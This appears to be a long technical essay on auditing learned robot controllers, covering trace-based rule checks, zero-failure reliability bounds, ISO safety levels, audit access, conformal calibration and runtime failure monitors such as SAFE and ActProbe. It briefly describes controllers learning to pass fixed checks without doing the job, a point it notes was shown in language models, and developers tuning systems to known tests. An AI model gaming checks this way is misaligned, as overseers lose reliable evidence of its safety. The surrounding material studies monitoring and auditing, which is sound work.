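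Another error could have mattered more in a real inspection. The text gives 18% as the compliance rate for the rule on lingering near obstacles, but in the tables 18% is the rate for reaching the goal on time. The designers then increased the penalty for being close to obstacles, although the regulator had supposedly given that rule low priority.

It is also unclear how much of the robot's improvement came from the regulator's advice. Sakano and colleagues describe the first controller as under-trained, and they gave it a few hundred more training episodes along with the new penalties. They did not train a comparison model for just as long with the old penalties. The study does show that a person with only traces and six written rules can find out which rules a controller breaks most often.

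### What a finite trace can refute

Once a trace records a clear violation of the speed limit, nothing later in the run can undo it. Rules like this are safety properties, which means that every violation shows up within some finite stretch of the trace. An auditor can use a trace to show that the arm broke such a rule, but not that it will keep to the rule after the recording ends.

By contrast, a recording can confirm the rule "The arm eventually returns to its home position" but cannot refute it. One return confirms it, but if the recording shows none, the arm might still return a second after it stops. Some rules can't be confirmed or refuted by any trace. "Every jam eventually clears" is one, if it applies for as long as the cell operates. A jam still present at the end of the record may clear later, and even if every jam so far has cleared, the next one may not. No monitor watching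 the cell could ever justify a verdict either way, so the rule is unmonitorable. A single trace also can't settle "The controller fails less than once in a thousand runs", because a failure rate is a property of many runs.

A deadline usually solves the problem. "The arm returns within 3 seconds" is a safety property, because a trace that shows 3 seconds without a return refutes it. Before the 3 seconds are up, the trace may not hold enough data for a verdict. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) deals with this case. Predicting the outcome before the deadline is a separate task. Someone still has to choose the deadline. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety checks for simulated kitchen robots, allows 5 seconds for a released object to settle. Huang and colleagues point out that without a limit, the monitor could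 only declare a failure at the last frame, so the verdict would depend on when somebody stopped recording.

"Until" can cause a similar problem. A rule might require a robot to leave a jar where it is until the lid is on. Under the standard definition, the lid must go on at some point, so a robot that does nothing breaks the rule. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks, uses a "weak until" that also accepts runs in which the lid never goes on and the jar never moves. As a result, all its rules are safety properties.

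The drawback is that an idle robot now counts as safe. Three VLAs that had no training on the benchmark's tasks kept to the rules in 78% to 83% of runs, but in between half and four-fifths of those safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. In the runs where it did touch one, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. A safety rule therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether the robot did any work. A measure of task success also needs a safety check, because among the VLAs that Peng and colleagues trained on the tasks, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule.

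### Rules that need the position of the part

An arm's own sensors supply nearly everything needed to check the speed rule, but checking "do not drop the bracket" requires facts about the bracket. *SafeManip* shows how many facts such rules can require. It applies ten short templates, such as "once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until release", to seven robot models on 90 simulated tasks. On the harder of its two benchmarks, between 29% and 42% of each model's runs broke at least one rule.

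The program counts a released object as settled if something suitable supports it, it moves at less than 50 mm/s relative to that support, it is hardly rotating, and the gripper is more than 1 cm clear of it. The simulator supplies exact values for every contact, position and velocity, which a factory would have to estimate. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 robot checks, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) make the broader point that a rule can give strong guarantees only if its criteria, its estimates of the scene and its physical assumptions are right.

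Suppose a camera in the bracket cell locates the bracket to within 2 mm. That is accurate enough to detect a 30 mm slip, the threshold in *SafeManip*, but too coarse to show whether the bracket is fully seated. Checking the seating rule therefore requires a sensor in the fixture, like Neuromeka's load cell.

When Peng and colleagues moved part of their benchmark to a real arm, a human operator had to judge the runs because their monitor reads the simulator's state. Across 12 matched settings with 30 runs each, success rates in simulation and reality were strongly correlated (0.91, where 1 is perfect), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). The scenes matched only approximately and the runs were judged differently, so it is hard to know which difference caused this. Either way, a violation rate from a simulator is weak evidence of the rate on the factory floor.

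Rules that read well can give wrong verdicts even with perfect data. Taken literally, the grasp template fails a run that ends with the object still safely in the gripper. It also passes a run in which the object slips out and lands on something, because the signals resemble those of a release. Huang and colleagues replaced the template with two rules, one about slipping during the grasp and one about whether the grasp ended deliberately. After all such repairs, the ten templates had become 20 rules built from 52 separate yes-or-no conditions.

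Choosing the thresholds takes as much judgment as choosing the wording. *SafeManip* counts a forbidden contact only if it lasts for more than 20 frames (one second), and ignores how hard the contact is, so a violent half-second blow passes and a light two-second touch fails. The researchers chose this figure because 90% of the contacts they measured were no longer than that, and they acknowledge that the data contained no natural cut-off. The threshold may be sensible for filtering out harmless grazes in a simulated kitchen, but it would be indefensible as a rule for protecting an operator.

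A human reviewer examined all 81 violations the monitor had flagged in recordings of human demonstrations and agreed with every one. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms on such recordings. The reviewer checked only 19 of the cases it had passed, which is too few to say much about how often it misses violations.

### Who writes the rules, and what they omit

The operator often knows what a good insertion looks like but has probably never seen an STL formula, so the person who writes the formula may be someone who has never inserted a bracket. Supporters of formal rules often reply that other people can at least read the rules and check them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* by showing 62 people sets of STL rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and asking whether every plan that obeyed the rules would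 win.

The participants were right 45% of the time, with three possible answers. They tended to approve what they saw, and when the rules left room for a loss, they usually missed it. Plain English wording and decision trees did not significantly improve on raw formulas. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident. The game is very different from a factory, and judging all the plans that a set of rules permits is harder than judging one trace. But engineers make that same judgment when they sign off a set of rules as sufficient.

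One alternative is to let people judge examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user who cannot write temporal logic labels runs as acceptable or not, and a program discards every candidate rule that disagrees with the labels. The program should choose runs that the remaining rules classify differently, so that each label eliminates some of them. An operator could teach a rule about brackets this way. However, if none of the available signals distinguishes a scratched bracket from a clean one, no number of labels will produce a rule against scratches.

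A missing rule is harder to find than an incorrect one, because it leaves no failed runs to investigate. The arm in the bracket cell could insert a bracket upside down at 200 mm/s and 40 N and pass every rule described so far. It could also swing its elbow at 600 mm/s, since the speed rule covers only the effector. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, where a "safe" run is one that broke none of the written rules but may have been unsafe in some other way.

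Retraining can make omissions worse. A controller rewarded for passing a fixed set of checks may learn to pass them without doing the job well. Wan and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this in language models on reasoning tasks and not in robots, but the incentive is the same. *ROVER* is open to the problem because it uses the same rules to guide retraining and to measure the result. Sakano and colleagues would also like designers to have the rules during training. That is reasonable for a speed limit, which a designer ought to know, but a regulator could keep a few other checks private and use them only for the final assessment.

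A plant can also have someone inspect a random sample of parts from runs that passed, and write a new rule whenever a part is bad. A routine quality check found Neuromeka's two half-seated cables.

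## From recorded runs to a claim about the controller

Suppose the bracket cell has run 3,000 cycles, a day and a half of work, and every trace has passed every rule. The owner would like to conclude that the controller is safe. The records show only that 3,000 past runs were safe, and a claim about the controller needs five more premises:

- The checks detect every failure.
- Future runs resemble the recorded ones.
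- The runs are independent, so that each is a fresh test of the controller.
- The controller does not change.
- There are enough runs to support the claim.

If the other premises hold, arithmetic settles how many runs are enough, so it is easiest to grant them for the moment.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that a single cycle fails. The chance of n clean cycles in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller with a high p is unlikely to produce a long clean record, so the record rules out high values. To find where the ruling out stops, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

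(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so if none of the n runs fails, the upper bound on p is about 3/n at 95% confidence and about 4.6/n at 99% confidence.

After 3,000 cycles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 cycles. A controller with that failure rate would still get through 3,000 cycles without a failure about one time in twenty, so at 2,000 cycles a day the owner can't rule out two failures a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million cycles without a failure, or 1,500 days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million cycles.

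The 95% describes how often the method is right over repeated use, not the chance that this controller is good. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to calculate the chance of future success directly. They find that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run without failure for time t₀ has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running without failure for a further time t. If time is counted in cycles, a controller that has completed 3,000 cycles without failure has a 60% chance of completing the next 2,000 without failure, and a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000.

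An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a better position, but most of the final confidence then has to come from those reasons rather than from testing. In one of their examples, someone who wants to believe that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

### The failure rates that safety standards demand

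A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, so it is built to a stated reliability. Standards limit how often it may fail dangerously. *Machine Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the limits for the five performance levels in the machinery standard ISO 13849. The last two columns below apply the zero-failure bound to these limits. Each bracket takes 20 seconds, so the cell works about 11 hours a day.

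| Performance level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Clean hours needed | Time for one bracket cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 7 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 74 years |
| c | 3 in 1 million hours | 1 million | 250 years |
| d | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 740 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 7,400 years |

The 1,500 clean days that support "one in a million cycles" would not be enough for even the lowest level. The cell makes 180 insertions an hour, so one in a million cycles is about one every 5,600 hours, which is too frequent for that level.

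Robot makers have mostly had to meet level d. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) reports that a draft of the revised robot standard would have let them instead show fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures in 10 million hours. One bracket cell would need nearly 1,700 years to demonstrate that rate. According to IBF Solutions, the final version largely drops the blanket requirement and lets the level vary with the safety function.

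Engineers check these limits by calculation, because direct observation would take centuries. Lundteigen's example is a switch that stops a circular saw when someone opens its door. Engineers look up how many operations it takes before 10% of such switches fail dangerously (20 million in the example), do the same for the relay that cuts the power, and calculate a mean time to dangerous failure, which is about 50,000 years for a door that opens once a day. The method works because manufacturers can measure how these parts wear out by operating them quickly. A neural network fails because it handles some scenes badly, not because it wears out, and no catalogue lists how often that will happen.

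Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty decades before robots had neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear does not make testing practical either. Extrapolating from the first six repairs to one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take 340,000 years.

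Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion independently. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such extreme reliability from complex software. In the bracket cell, this means leaving the speed limit to a separate safety controller. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do, rejecting some readers' view that their earlier paper set a fixed limit. A maker with 1,000 identical bracket cells could collect level d's 3 million hours in about nine months, if the other premises held.

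### When past runs resemble future ones

The assumptions behind such a claim often don't hold. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* for assessors who meet developers who have a long failure-free log and want to "put in the numbers". Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the log, not just similar.

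One example is a program with a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the program then stops doing its normal job. The log contains no case of this because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. A new customer's equipment matches the log in every respect except that it occasionally sends that combination. The program then fails repeatedly, even though its log was long and accurate and showed no failures.

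They also describe software that its developer had deliberately designed not to depend on satellite navigation signals. When assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Logs recorded while the signals were present would not have revealed this problem, however many were collected.

A controller that uses cameras never receives exactly the same sequence of images twice, so an auditor cannot require an identical mix of inputs. The auditor can instead define a population, such as brackets from two named suppliers in the present bins under the present lamps, sample from it and limit the claim to it. A wider claim needs a different count. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out, for example, that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, however many times the robot handled each one.

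Suppose the 3,000 clean cycles used brackets from six production batches. The sample size for a claim about future batches is then six. Even if those six were chosen at random, the exact form of the 95% bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), would allow up to 39% of future batches to cause trouble.

### Independence and undetected failures

Runs on a factory floor also affect one another. If the arm knocks a bracket askew on one cycle, the bracket is still askew on the next. Jobs in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, likewise start from whatever the previous job left behind. The paper warns that counting the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and recommends counting whole runs or allowing for the dependence. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that trials may also succeed or fail together because they share equipment or operators.

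In an extreme case, the brackets come in bins of 50 and the position of each bin decides whether all 50 insertions succeed. Then 3,000 cycles amount to 60 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%. A real cell will fall somewhere in between, and an engineer can estimate where by checking whether failures cluster by bin, shift or batch.

Laboratories avoid much of the problem by resetting the scene. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), an operator randomly rearranges the scene before every real-world attempt, so it is reasonable to treat the attempts as independent. A factory can't do this during production, but it can set aside an hour a week for randomised trials.

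Ladkin and Littlewood's method applies only to programs whose output is determined by their input. A random controller meets this condition if the starting noise is counted as part of the input, but the cell must then draw its noise the same way in testing and production. If an engineer resets the random number generator to the same seed before every test cycle but not in production, 3,000 cycles test the controller on only one sequence of noise.

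The 3/n bound also assumes that the checks catch every failure. If they catch nine in ten, the bound rises only to about 3.3/n. But if no check can detect an upside-down bracket, even a million clean records put no limit on how often the arm makes that mistake.

### What the numbers in robot research support

Most published evaluations of learned controllers are far too small to support claims like these. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose controllers, runs each controller ten times per task. It puts the 95% interval for a single task at plus or minus 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about individual tasks, which narrows the interval to about plus or minus 10 points. The averages it reports over all tasks are much more precise, but they are of little use to a factory with one task.

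For ten runs at 90% success, *RoboLab* gives a margin of plus or minus 19 points, which would extend to 109%. Symmetric intervals are unreliable near 100%, where a production controller has to work. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists it for every possible result of ten trials. Nine successes give 60% to 98%, and ten give 72% to 100%, so a robot that succeeds in all ten trials may still fail more than a quarter of the time.

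The same formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.2% for the failure rate in Neuromeka's factory trial, which had two failures in 324 insertions. At the bracket cell's pace, that would be 3 to 44 failures a day. The interval is somewhat too narrow, because each motor had three insertions and a badly placed motor could spoil more than one of them.

### Getting more from each run

Running each scene several times can show whether a controller that samples its actions fails at random or only in particular scenes. Suppose a controller fails in 1% of runs. It may have a 1% chance of failure in every scene, or it may always fail in one scene out of a hundred. Running 1,000 scenes once each can't distinguish these cases, but running 100 scenes ten times each probably will. The owner needs to know which case applies, because a second attempt at a failed scene would nearly always succeed in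 the first case and would be useless in the second. However, repeating 100 scenes gives a less precise estimate of the average failure rate, since they represent the population less well than 1,000 would.

Stopping a comparison early can also reduce the number of runs. But an engineer who applies an ordinary significance test after every run will eventually see a "significant" difference between two controllers that is due to chance. Sequential tests set stricter limits at each check to keep the overall risk of error fixed. *Physical AI* reports that one such test, for controllers trained by imitation, used 10 to 50 trials and reduced the number needed by up to 32%.

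A sequential test can reject a bad controller at its first few failures, but it does not reduce the number of clean cycles needed for the zero-failure bound. Any rule that accepts a controller after 2,000 clean cycles will accept one that fails once in 1,000 cycles about 14% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less often than that still takes at least 3,000 clean cycles.

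Simulators can supply the missing runs, but their results may be wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether a few real runs can correct the results of many simulated ones and still give a valid confidence interval. The basic method is to run some scenes both in simulation and on the real arm, then adjust the simulated success rate by the average difference. Suppose the simulated bracket cell succeeds in 97% of 10,000 scenes. The engineer also runs the real arm in 100 of those scenes, and it succeeds in 90 where the simulator predicted 96. The corrected estimate is 97 − 6 = 91%.

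How much this helps depends on whether the simulator fails in the same scenes as the real arm. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a correction of this kind saved up to a quarter of the hardware trials when simulated and real results agreed closely, and none when they were almost uncorrelated. Simulation probably matches reality better on task success than on safety. In the household benchmark described earlier, simulated and real safety violations showed almost no correlation, so a simulator may save little work on safety, the question that matters most. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that when simulated tests take almost no effort to run, the main doubt becomes whether the test software is correct, including the part that decides what counts as a failure.

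### Searching for bad behaviour

Random testing mostly covers scenes that cause the controller no difficulty. An auditor can instead search for scenes that make the controller fail. Engineers call this black-box safety validation when the search adjusts the scene without using the controller's internals. The robustness value is a convenient guide for the search because it shows whether a change to the scene has brought the arm closer to breaking a rule.

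A search for the worst possible case tends to produce scenes that would never occur. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. Someone who plans to use the car only in New York City would rather know that it swerves, though less violently, when a pedestrian steps towards it at low speed. The *RoCUS* method therefore looks for scenes that are both likely and revealing.

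The user supplies a probability for each scene and a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as jerkiness or, in the bracket cell, peak force. The search then samples scenes and starting noise in proportion to

(how strongly the run shows the behaviour) × (chance of the noise) × (chance of the scene)

The method begins with a random scene, makes a small change, runs the controller in simulation and recalculates this product. It keeps the change if the product has risen, and only sometimes if it has fallen. The full rule also corrects for changes that are easier to make in one direction than the other. After thousands of steps, the scenes visited form a collection of plausible situations that produce the behaviour. Including the noise lets the method also work for a controller that samples its actions.

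In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues looked for layouts that let a simulated robot cross an arena in nearly a straight line. For a controller built from steering formulas, they expected obstacles to lie evenly on either side of a clear diagonal corridor. They also found slightly more obstacles at the two ends of the corridor, a side effect of the formulas. In another case, they used the results to find and improve poorly chosen settings.

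For the bracket cell, such a search might find that force climbs whenever a bracket leans against the left wall of the bin. The auditor should then test this case on the real arm, since the simulator's contact forces may be wrong. The number of bad scenes found is not a failure rate, because the search targeted them. Estimating a rate also requires counting how often brackets lean against that wall in production. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it appears, and the zero-failure bound does not apply to it, because the scenes were not a random sample of future work.

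### Conformal calibration

Some claims concern a runtime monitor, which gives each run a score that rises when something seems wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal calibration sets that threshold from held-out runs, meaning runs not used to build the monitor.

Suppose an engineer has 99 successful held-out runs and will accept false alarms on 5% of successful runs. The engineer records the monitor's highest score in each run, sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 95th. If a new successful run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however the monitor and the controller work.

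At 2,000 cycles a day, a 5% false alarm rate means 100 false alarms a day, which no operator would tolerate. To reduce them to two a day, a rate of 0.1%, the engineer needs at least 999 successful runs, with the threshold at the highest score among them. These rates are averages over all the sets of runs that the engineer might have collected, so one particular set of 99 could easily give a threshold with a true rate of 3% or 8% rather than 5%.

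Wan and colleagues describe the same procedure for predictions. If a program predicts that an insertion will stay 9 N below the force limit, and its errors on held-out runs were within 6 N in 95% of cases, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the force will stay at least 3 N below the limit.

The assumption that new runs resemble old ones is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the calibration runs and the new run together does not change their joint probability. Dust that collects on a lens over several weeks violates this assumption, as does a film of oil on the brackets. The scores may then rise and set off alarms all day, or fall and leave the monitor silent. In either case, the guarantee no longer holds for a threshold set last month.

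The guarantee limits false alarms on good runs, not missed failures, and people tend to read too much into it. A monitor that produced random scores could be calibrated to raise false alarms on 5% of good runs, and it would catch only 5% of the failures. Engineers need failed runs to measure how many failures a monitor misses, and a controller good enough to deploy produces few of them.

### The case against auditing from outside

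So far the auditor has needed only records and a chance to run the robot. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough for AI systems in general. In their terms, an auditor with black-box access chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and with white-box access the auditor can see the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results.

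Their main argument is that there are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and the results depend on those guesses. Testing can entirely miss behaviour that occurs only under rare conditions. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and so find failures faster than by trial and error.

A second argument is that, from outside, an auditor can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a model and the filter that screens its outputs. In the bracket cell, the safety controller is the filter, and it hides any forbidden speeds that the VLA commands. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers may tune a system to tests they know.

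An auditor who has only recorded runs can do less than a black-box auditor, who can at least choose what to test. But some of the missing access is easy to grant. Saved action chunks, for instance, show the commanded speeds without anyone opening the model. A list of the training demonstrations might show that none of them included an oily bracket, and the auditor would know to test that first. For a robot, an auditor can probably learn more per hour of work from this outside-the-box information than from the weights.

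Others defend testing from outside as a starting point. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper also describes queries as easy to repeat and their results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This fits software that answers questions, but each query to a robot takes 20 seconds and requires a bracket, and the next scene is never quite the same. Feeding saved images to the network is faster, but it tests only the action chunks and not what happens when the arm carries them out.

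Auditors often can't choose how much access they get. *Access Denied* (2025) collects complaints from researchers that outside auditors struggle to obtain even the data they need. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that growing commercial secrecy makes black-box methods more attractive. It also notes that no single party sees everything, because internal teams know the model best but outsiders see behaviour that may never appear in controlled tests.

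Access labels can be ambiguous in a contract. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by the items an investigator holds, and uses "grey-box" for someone with operating logs but no weights. The owner of the bracket cell would have grey-box access under that definition, but black-box access under Casper and colleagues' definition. A purchaser who wants saved chunks, noise seeds and a description of the training data should therefore list them by name.

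Casper and colleagues argue persuasively that a clean black-box audit can't establish the absence of dangerous behaviour, and the zero-failure bound separately supports the same conclusion. Access to the weights would not supply the missing 740 years. It is hard to dispute their more modest recommendation that an audit should state the auditors' access and methods, so that readers can judge how much the result is worth.

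### What an update does to the evidence

All of this evidence applies to only one version of the controller. Suppose that after 750 days and 1.5 million cycles without a failure, halfway to supporting a claim of one failure in a million cycles, the arm drops a bracket and the supplier retrains the network to correct the fault. Littlewood and Strigini explain why it is unsafe to count the earlier cycles as evidence for the retrained controller. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. The only way they see to gain confidence that a repair has not introduced a fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

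In their data from a command-and-control system, reliability improved slowly even when repairs worked. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130, the mean time had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. The frequent faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings less improvement. They report that some large programs reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

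Engineers of ordinary machines limit the risk by changing one part at a time and keeping the parts separate. They can't isolate changes this way when they retrain a network, because retraining can alter any of the weights and therefore the response to any scene. Littlewood and Strigini also note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so an auditor can't apply evidence from the old model to the retrained one on the grounds that they are almost the same.

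Some of the old record remains useful. An engineer can give the old and new networks the same saved images and starting noise, then compare the action chunks they produce. If these differ by less than a millimetre in 100,000 recorded scenes, a sudden change in behaviour during ordinary work is unlikely. Where they differ widely, the engineer knows which scenes to try on the real arm. The comparison rules out some problems, but the old network's clean cycles still can't be counted towards the new one's total, because the comparison doesn't cover scenes outside the record and small differences can add up over a run.

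An update can change the controller's behaviour without changing its weights. Cutting the flow-matching steps from ten to five to save time changes the action chunks the network generates. Executing 12 steps of each chunk instead of 8 changes how quickly the robot reacts to a slipping bracket. A new camera changes the network's input, and softer gripper fingers change the effect of its actions. The recorded runs are therefore evidence about a particular configuration, which the log has to identify.

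The update schedule limits what one cell can establish about each version. If the supplier sends a new version every 30 days, each version completes only 60,000 cycles. Even with no failures, the bound on the failure rate cannot fall below one in 20,000, or one failure every ten days. A hundred cells running the same version could reach one in 2 million in that time, but only if the owners pool their records and their brackets, bins and lighting are alike.

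## Whether looking inside adds anything to watching the actions

The operator of the bracket cell can't tell from a failure rate over thousands of cycles whether the current cycle is going wrong. Runtime monitors try to detect this. Some use the network's activations, so the supplier must give access to the running model. Others use only the action chunks, which anyone can read if the cell saves them. If activations gave much better warnings, owners and auditors would have a strong reason to insist on access to them.

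Warning of a failure is a separate task from explaining it, though. An operator can act on a reliable alarm without knowing the cause of the failure, while an engineer repairing the controller needs to know the cause but can wait until the evening to find out.

### Activations, repeated samples and single chunks

*SAFE* (June 2025) begins by mapping the last-layer activations of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that predicts actions as tokens, so that similar activations lie close together. Activations from failing runs gathered in the same region across ten long simulated tasks. In one run, the activations entered this region after the robot dropped a pot.

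The SAFE monitor is a network of one or two layers that turns activations into a failure score. It learns from runs labelled as successes or failures and doesn't need the moment of failure marked. The SAFE-MLP version scores each step separately and adds up the results, while SAFE-LSTM carries a memory from one step to the next.

STAC, part of the Sentinel monitor that Agia and colleagues published in 2024, samples the controller repeatedly instead of reading its activations. At each decision, it draws many action chunks from the same observation, each with different starting noise. It then compares them with the chunks from the previous decision, over the moments that both sets cover. Drawing many chunks helps because a controller that can grip a bracket from the left or the right may switch between them by chance. With enough draws, both options appear in both sets, so the sets still agree.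 Sentinel also uses a separate vision-language model to judge from the camera images whether the task is progressing. FIPER, from 2025, combines a measure of how much resampled actions vary with a measure of how unfamiliar the images are.

Resampling takes time. STAC originally used 256 samples, with networks much smaller than a VLA. In *SAFE*'s tests, drawing ten samples instead of one took 1.52 times as long with π0 and 2.21 times as long with π0-FAST. The bracket cell needs a new chunk every 0.4 seconds. If its network takes 0.25 seconds to produce one, ten samples would take 0.38 seconds at π0's ratio, which is within the limit, but 0.55 seconds at π0-FAST's, which is too late. SAFE itself adds less than a millisecond.

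Researchers usually compare monitors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random failed run above a random successful one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In three simulated settings, on tasks the monitors had not trained on, STAC with ten samples averaged 0.651. STAC-Single, which compares one chunk of actions with the next, averaged 0.737, and SAFE-MLP, which reads the model's activations, averaged 0.795. Reading activations therefore helped, but nearly all the advantage over STAC-Single came from one simulator. With π0-FAST, STAC beat both versions of SAFE.

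### ActProbe's two signals

STAC-Single's good result suggests that a single chunk per decision may be enough. Huang and colleagues tested this idea in June 2026 with ActProbe, which computes two numbers from each new chunk. Temporal consistency error (TCE) measures how much the new chunk disagrees with the unused part of the old one. Action chunk magnitude (ACM) measures how large the new actions are:

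TCE = Σ (old value − new value)² / ((H − s) · D)

ACM = √( Σ (new value)² )

Here D is the number of values in each action. The first sum covers the H − s steps that the two chunks share, and the second covers all H steps of the new chunk.

Suppose a chunk has four steps, the robot executes two, and each action is a single number, the distance to move down in millimetres. The old chunk was 5, 5, 4, 3, so its predictions for the next two steps are 4 and 3. If the new chunk is 4, 2, 1, 1, the differences are 0 and 1. TCE is (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5, and ACM is √(16 + 4 + 1 + 1), or about 4.7. If the bracket has jammed, the new chunk might be −4, −5, 6, 8, which backs the arm out and then pushes harder. Both differences are 8, so TCE is (8² + 8²)/2 = 64, and ACM rises to about 11.9.

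TCE can also rise when nothing is wrong, such as when a bracket slips and the controller correctly adjusts, or when fresh noise switches the grip from left to right. ActProbe therefore feeds both numbers and the elapsed time into a small network with a memory, which learns from labelled runs what usually precedes a failure. The written instruction sets the memory's starting state. The monitor has about 24,000 parameters and takes 3 milliseconds per chunk. It raises an alarm when its highest score so far passes a threshold set by conformal calibration.

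The meaning of the signals depends on how the controller outputs actions. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, predicts one action at a time, so its TCE becomes the difference between consecutive actions. A controller that predicts longer chunks and executes each one in full leaves no overlap to compare. If the actions are target positions rather than movements, ACM largely reflects where the arm is.

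### How ActProbe compares with SAFE

Huang and colleagues tested four VLAs in five simulated settings. They collected 50 runs per task. For each task in the training set, they used about 35 of those runs for training. The table gives the ROC-AUC after the first quarter of a run. LIBERO-10 has long tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa has kitchen tasks.

| Setting | ActProbe, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, familiar | SAFE-LSTM, familiar | ActProbe, new tasks | SAFE-MLP, new | SAFE-LSTM, new |
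|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.592 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.559 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa, short | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.709 | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.613 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.731 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, long | 0.827 | 0.747 | 0.809 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
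| Average | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.738 | 0.648 | 0.624 |

On new tasks, ActProbe beat both versions of SAFE in all four settings. On familiar tasks, the averages are close, and ActProbe lost to SAFE-MLP with OpenVLA and to both versions of SAFE with π0.5 on short kitchen tasks. The results in the table fit Huang and colleagues' explanation that activations mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a monitor trained on them partly learns the training scenes.

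A factory cell that does one task all day is closer to the familiar columns, where neither signal has a clear advantage. Actions may still be the better choice if the supplier updates the model often. An ActProbe trained on GR00T and applied to π0.5 without retraining scored between 0.58 and 0.70 across six types of task. These scores are weak, but an activation monitor probably couldn't transfer between the models at all, because two networks don't share a set of activations.

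ActProbe's success also depends on the written instruction, not only on the actions. Without the instruction, it scored below SAFE-MLP in two of five groups of GR00T tasks. On coffee-making tasks, it scored 0.628 without the instruction and 0.823 with it, while SAFE-MLP scored 0.774. The instruction may help partly by identifying tasks that fail more often, a benefit that a robot cell with only one task would not get.

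Elapsed time may also have raised ActProbe's score. Failed simulated runs usually last until the time limit, so if "the first quarter" means a quarter of each run's own length, it covers more steps in a failed run than in a quick success. ActProbe could use that difference because it receives the elapsed time as an input. SAFE-MLP's running total would give it a similar advantage, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

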